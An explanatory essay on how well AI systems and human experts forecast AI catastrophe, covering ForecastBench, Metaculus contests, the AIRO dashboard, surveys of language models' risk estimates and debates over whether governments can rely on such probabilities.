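ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's own test. Each round has 500 questions. Half ask about data series such as share prices and conflict deaths, and half come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute adjusts each forecaster's Brier score *B* for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

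$$\text{index} = (1 - \sqrt{B}) \times 100$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. On the overall ranking, which averages the two halves, the institute found no significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). But the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have faced different questions. The institute has to extrapolate from the superforecasters' old scores and warns that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

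Forecasters also get a large hint on the market half of the test, because they see the market's own price from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this price would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters improved on it by a clear margin. With so many entries, a couple could do so by luck, but Dominus gives these two results more credit because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

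The institute also runs plain language models, which lack the tournament entries' tools, with and without the market price. They score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Nobody has a reliable price for AI catastrophe. The better systems partly make up for a missing price by searching, but on this subject they will mostly find other people's guesses.

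An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the contest that ended on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built it in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and that it beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. This could mean that a good AI forecaster is now easy to build, or that luck plays a large part in a contest with about fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

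The comparison with professionals is a better test because Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead of 0.26 points, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The result is consistent with a modest advantage for either side, but it rules out anything like the professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding weak bots hurt the bot team's performance, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

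Some AI forecasters have also made money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed, since a program can search hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes that a person would need hours to find. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because the easy money was gone.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

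On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts about disasters. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general ability compiled by Epoch AI, with only one model from each family. The first four were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The headline number is the unweighted median of their forecasts. For AI catastrophe, the medians can be set beside those from human panels:

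| Median chance of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

AI systems now have a record on short-term questions similar to the superforecasters', but AIRO's estimate for 2100 is almost six times theirs. This makes it harder to justify preferring the superforecasters' estimate because of their record. Their estimate is four years old, and they might give a higher one today. But LEAP's experts answered only a few months before AIRO's launch, and their estimate is less than half of AIRO's.

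AIRO's numbers are close to those of the XPT's AI experts at every date. This could be a coincidence, or the models could have reached the same view by reasoning about the same risks. The XPT's results have been public since 2023, so the models may instead have learned them in training or found them by searching. In that case, the agreement adds no evidence beyond the experts' own forecasts.

General pessimism explains only a little of the gap between AIRO and LEAP. AIRO gives a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 10%. Crudely subtracting the AI figures leaves 6.7% and 5% for other causes. The models therefore assign a much higher probability than the experts to an AI catastrophe in particular.

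The four forecasts behind the median also differed fivefold for 2050, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so replacing one model could move the median even if nothing had changed in the world. On 23 September, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as below 5%, though the institute had published 6% less than two weeks earlier. Either the dashboard's estimate had dropped since then or Harford's figure was a mistake.

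Another difficulty is that AIRO's record won't belong to one forecaster. A person who became a superforecaster in 2012 is still the same forecaster when asked about 2100, but newer models will probably have replaced all four of AIRO's original models by the time its questions about 2030 resolve. Researchers would then know how accurate Opus 5 had been but would be reading forecasts from newer models.

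### Testing the small disasters

The best argument for AI forecasters is that they can answer many questions without getting tired, whereas McCluskey complained that the XPT gave people too many. AIRO's models forecast many kinds of harm, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents caused by misaligned AI, at several levels of severity and for periods from six months to 2100. Harford points out that people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

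This would make it easier to check forecasts of 1%, which takes about 300 questions, a requirement that has held back human tournaments. Some AI systems have already answered about 3,000 of ForecastBench's market questions, and by Dominus's count about half of all such forecasts are on questions priced within five points of 0% or 100%. That gives roughly 1,500 near-certain questions per system. If the institute withheld the prices and a system gave forecasts close to 1% on a fifth of those questions, the institute would have enough to check them. No superforecaster has answered that many questions about unlikely events.

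AIRO's ladder of disasters is harder to use. A disaster can reach a threshold through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage, with $220 billion treated as equal to 100,000 deaths. A cyberattack that costs $220 billion and kills nobody would count the same as one that kills 100,000 people. The incident forecasts also cover cumulative harm, so a hundred accidents that each kill ten people could add up to a thousand deaths, whereas an AI catastrophe has to come from one event.

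Even if AI forecasters had a perfect record on small disasters, estimating the probability of AI catastrophe from it would require a long extrapolation. Suppose they put a 20% chance on incidents that kill a thousand people and are well calibrated. AI catastrophe requires about 800,000 times as many deaths. If the probability falls with size according to a power law, a tail exponent of 0.28 gives a 0.44% chance of catastrophe, close to AIRO's figure for 2030, and an exponent of 0.5 gives 0.02%. Researchers would need many small disasters of varied sizes to tell those exponents apart, and a takeover by a hostile system may not follow the same pattern as accidents.

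### Where the numbers come from

AI systems learn from human-written text, including the estimates of AI risk that they are supposed to check. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the no-deadline version of Grace's survey question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word. The models had no web access, and Kauk ran every query five times.

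The models, which came from 33 developers, gave a median answer of 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect the training data and developers' choices in shaping their models' behaviour.

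The 10% is also twice the researchers' own median, possibly because well-known individual estimates of AI risk lean high, as those in *The AI Risk Spectrum* did. A model that learns from published opinion would reflect that bias as well as the survey results.

Two of Kauk's findings fit less well with the idea that the models simply repeat what people have written. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher upper end to their range. Better models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may just reproduce more of what people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training and seeing whether its answer changes. Until someone does this,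 averaging AI forecasts with the surveys risks counting the same opinions twice.

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI, which was the superforecasters' worst mistake. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. Telling a model to assume that fast progress is likely doesn't fix this. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that the model then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

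The same staff had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. AIRO relies on conditional forecasts to estimate how risk varies with AI progress. Its models forecast that the best score on Epoch AI's index would reach 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The direction is plausible, but the size of the increase deserves less trust than AIRO's forecasts of single events.

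The weakness may also affect the headline numbers. An estimate for 2100 depends on a series of conditional judgements, such as whether people will build very powerful AI, whether that AI would seek power, and whether anyone would stop it. A system that makes these judgements badly could still forecast next month's oil price well.

Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty and didn't give up hope, partly because AI experts had previously beaten superforecasters on AI and partly because the question was very different from those on which the systems had earned their records. Both reasons for doubt apply equally to AIRO's estimates for 2050 and 2100, including those Alexander might find easier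 to believe.

Researchers could test a model's long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades by training it only on old text, asking it to forecast what came next, and scoring its answers against history. No person could take this test, since people already know about modern events. The training text would have to contain no trace of later events, and the score would measure how well the model forecast wars, elections and economies in a world without advanced AI.

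## Can governments rely on these probabilities?

Governments are writing rules for AI now and can't wait for such tests. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials should set the existing estimates aside. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify, but not to people making such forecasts or companies using them. For example, an official who bars companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download owes a reason to everyone who loses by the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in October 2026, adding that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones.

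### Three ways to justify a number

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Finding a reference class for political events is harder, but still possible. No country had left the euro by 2015, yet Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could treat a Greek exit as another failed negotiation or another withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

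An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can depend heavily on which past cases AI is compared with. If an event has not happened in any of *n* similar cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Treating AI as the third great economic transformation, after farming and industry, gives a one in four chance that it kills a tenth of humanity, while treating it as one more major invention after a thousand others gives a chance of about 0.1%. A forecaster can average the two, but the weights are a matter of judgement.

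A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin farming. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a machine will need about as much computing as a human brain to match human abilities. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

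Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and in the XPT their judgements varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They think a good record on other questions doesn't make these forecasts more credible, just as nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

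They also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If they answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions to be confident that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

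This makes the problem look harder than it is, because a tournament can give both people the same questions and choose only unlikely events. When the true probabilities lie below 1%, the first forecaster's average advantage is about 0.0025 per question on the logarithmic score, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A 95% chance of finishing ahead then takes

$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.05}{0.0025}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}100 \text{ questions}$$

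That tournament would be large but feasible, especially for AI forecasters. It would show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not who is right about AI.

In her book *Prophecy*, quoted in The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a blunter conclusion from the spread of estimates: "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". Some of the spread that the newspaper describes comes from comparing answers to different questions. One group's 30.5% was for AI killing most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters' 2.1% was for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The rest of the spread is real, but ignorance is a poor reason to expect safety, since a person with no idea of the risk can't rule out 3%. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that would be hard to know if everyone were clueless. She also worries that frightened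 people hand power to whoever promises to protect them, which is a reason for officials to be careful about how they publicise a forecast, whether or not it is right.

### Deciding without a number

A government that does nothing about AI has also made a judgement about the risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in congressional hearings on AI assume the danger is big enough to discuss, but rarely say how big they think it is. Economists, by contrast, have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and unemployment since the 1960s, so anyone arguing about interest rates can say where they differ from the survey. Karger wants similar forecasts for catastrophic risks, even if the first numbers turn out to be wrong.

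The 2023 collaboration is good evidence that numbers can reveal where people disagree. Its participants found that they disagreed less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about when, which they would have struggled to discover if they had only called the risk "serious" or "speculative". But numbers can also hide a disagreement. Lina Khan offered 15% as an optimist's estimate, while Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. Karger accepts part of the criticism, saying there is less evidence so far that crowdsourced judgements help officials than that weather forecasts do. Officials find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers recruited online, and easier to rely on an analyst who can explain what might go wrong.

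Katja Grace points out on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet that investors price a company's risk of bankruptcy even though the company can't fail a thousand times to establish a frequency. Society already takes subjective probabilities seriously when they appear in a share price. One reader answered that traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas AI researchers usually don't. A more direct objection is that thousands of other companies have failed, so investors have a reference class.

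Narayanan and Kapoor not only distrust these probabilities but also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked how they could know that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The answer in their essay is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Many people would accept that as a political principle, but it determines who has to make the argument, not how large the risk is. Someone who thinks companies are imposing a danger on the public would put the burden on the companies.

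### Forecasting smaller harms

Both sides agree that forecasts are more useful for events that happen often enough for the forecasts to be checked. But the easiest questions to settle may not matter much. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that by 2040 machines would match humans in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that success in exams meant little for policy. They would prefer forecasts of changes in employment or of military spending on AI.

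For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But the institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

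The part of the forecast that anyone could check was wrong by five years or more. The 0.3% yearly chance is nearly as hard to check as a forecast of extinction, because such an event happens about once in 330 years. That estimate also concerns an epidemic about 8,000 times smaller than an AI catastrophe. The pseudonymous blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that any trend in deaths from AI would describe today's systems instead of the ones people fear.

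### What the low estimates imply

Suppose a government accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% anyway. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths from AI extinction by 2100 is

$$0.0038 \times 8 \text{ billion} \approx 30 \text{ million}$$

The experts' 3% probability of extinction implies 240 million expected deaths. The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% probability, and roughly 1.75 points of that are for disasters that kill at least 800 million people but fall short of extinction. Those disasters add at least 14 million expected deaths to the superforecasters' lower figure.

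The XPT's participants applied this kind of reasoning when they divided money and researchers among the risks. Hadshar reports that AI came first in eleven of the twelve rankings the two groups produced before and after the tournament. These rankings are the best evidence that a person can think AI extinction very unlikely and still want more done about it, but they don't show that the money would achieve anything. Hadshar notes that if nobody can reduce the risk, its size shouldn't affect how much people spend.

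An expected loss is also only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. In a separate survey by the XPT's organisers, college graduates gave median probabilities of extinction from AI of 2% in one question format and one in 30 million in another, which work out to 160 million and about 270 expected deaths. A finance ministry could base a budget on the first figure and ignore the second. This sensitivity to format is the strongest practical point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, and it applies to superforecasters and experts until somebody tests them with both formats.

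### When the gap would change a decision

The difference between 0.38% and 3% matters for some policies and not for others. Suppose that a policy removes a fraction *f* of the extinction risk *p*, but delays medical advances that would have saved *D* lives. Among *N* people alive, it saves more lives than it costs if

$$p > \frac{D}{f \times N}$$

The figures below are invented to show how the threshold works:

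| Policy | Lives lost through delay | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 100,000 | 1% | 0.125% |
| Ten-year slowdown | 10 million | 10% | 1.25% |
| Permanent ban | 500 million | 90% | 6.9% |

Both groups' estimates are high enough to justify the tests and too low to justify the ban, so a government needs to know which group is right only when deciding on the slowdown. That decision depends as much on how far the slowdown would reduce the risk as on the risk itself. If the slowdown removed half the danger, it would be justified at any probability of catastrophe above 0.25%, and both groups should support it. If it removed a fiftieth, the threshold would rise to 6.25%, and neither group should support it.

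The groups differ more about urgency. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 8,000 expected deaths, and the experts put it at 0.02%, or 1.6 million. The superforecasters also place more than nine-tenths of this century's risk after 2050. A government that trusts the superforecasters could spend years on research before imposing costly measures, but one that trusts the experts would take a greater risk by waiting.

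These sums count only people alive today. Counting a hundred future people for each living person would cut the threshold for the slowdown to about 0.012%, far below both estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this argument to Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward is decisive. Once the number of future people is large enough, the forecast hardly affects the answer, which depends mainly on how much weight officials give people who don't exist yet.

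### What a slowdown would achieve

LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what forecasters would believe if progress turned out to be slow, and it could be slow for many reasons, including a technical obstacle or a lack of investment. The forecasts therefore don't show that a government could cut the danger by four-fifths by slowing AI down.

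Suppose AI is either hard or easy to improve. If it is hard, progress is slow and the risk is 2%. If it is easy, progress is rapid and the risk is 10%, and a law that slowed it would leave the risk at 10% because companies would not use the extra years any more carefully. Forecasters who knew this would give exactly LEAP's answers, even though the law would not reduce the risk. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes the general point that if *A* has a 90% chance when you observe *B*, you still know nothing about its chance if you bring *B* about.

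The real effect of a slowdown is probably greater than zero, because a law could give society time to adapt. The law could also fail in ways the 2% doesn't account for, such as by holding back only the most careful companies. Nobody can determine the size of the effect from the two medians.

An unconditional estimate has a related flaw, because it already takes into account what people are expected to do to prevent a disaster. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of disaster is almost zero only because people intend to act, so it would be absurd to cancel the mission because the chance is low. The same reader doubted that anyone could define AI risk without such efforts, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% may be low because the forecaster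 expects governments to step in. If so, an official who cites it as a reason not to regulate would be undermining an assumption behind the estimate.

It is better to ask forecasters about policies directly. In the biological study, specialists put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered it to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get round their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Because AI's abilities were the same in both scenarios, the drop comes closer to estimating the effect of these measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) similarly consulted 24 American specialists to find the laws and policies most likely to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe.

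Researchers can't easily check forecasts of a law's effects, because they can't see what would have happened without the law. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to learn what the decision caused. A forecaster who does badly at this would be a poor guide to AI policy, though predicting the effects of a treaty is much harder.

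### What governments have done

A 2022 US law required an assessment of catastrophic threats to the world. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center assessed six, including AI and asteroid impacts, in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). (Anu Narayanan, its second author, is not the Narayanan who criticises AI forecasts.) Britain has chosen to plan without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the government's science office, GO-Science, says that departments use its descriptions of possible futures to test whether their policies would hold up, and that the scenarios "are not predictions". That method suits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that work across a range of risks, but it doesn't help a minister decide how much to spend on protection against the worst scenario.

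Researchers have used the XPT's forecasts more directly. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy called them the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but warned that they might not be correct. No government appears to have tied a rule to a probability of AI catastrophe.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving a regulator's AI forecasters read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company went ahead with its plans. Development would pause if the probability was high enough, and resume once it had fallen and stayed down for a set period. Each question would be as precise as a betting contract. One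 example is whether, if a model is released without extra safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people within a year, with access to the model a substantial cause.

The scheme answers some of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints, because the forecasters would have evidence that outsiders lack and would first have to prove themselves on frequent events such as release dates and security incidents. But forecasts of rare disasters would remain as hard to validate as before. Abaluck also leaves open the probability that should trigger a pause, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly demand action. At lower levels, the decision could depend on the choice of forecaster. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 from the models behind AIRO ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so with a 5% trigger for that question, whether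 a company had to stop would have depended on which model regulators used. Abaluck concedes that regulators would learn more from forecasts of how each possible remedy would change the risk. A forecast of the overall risk could show that they need to act, but not which remedy to choose.
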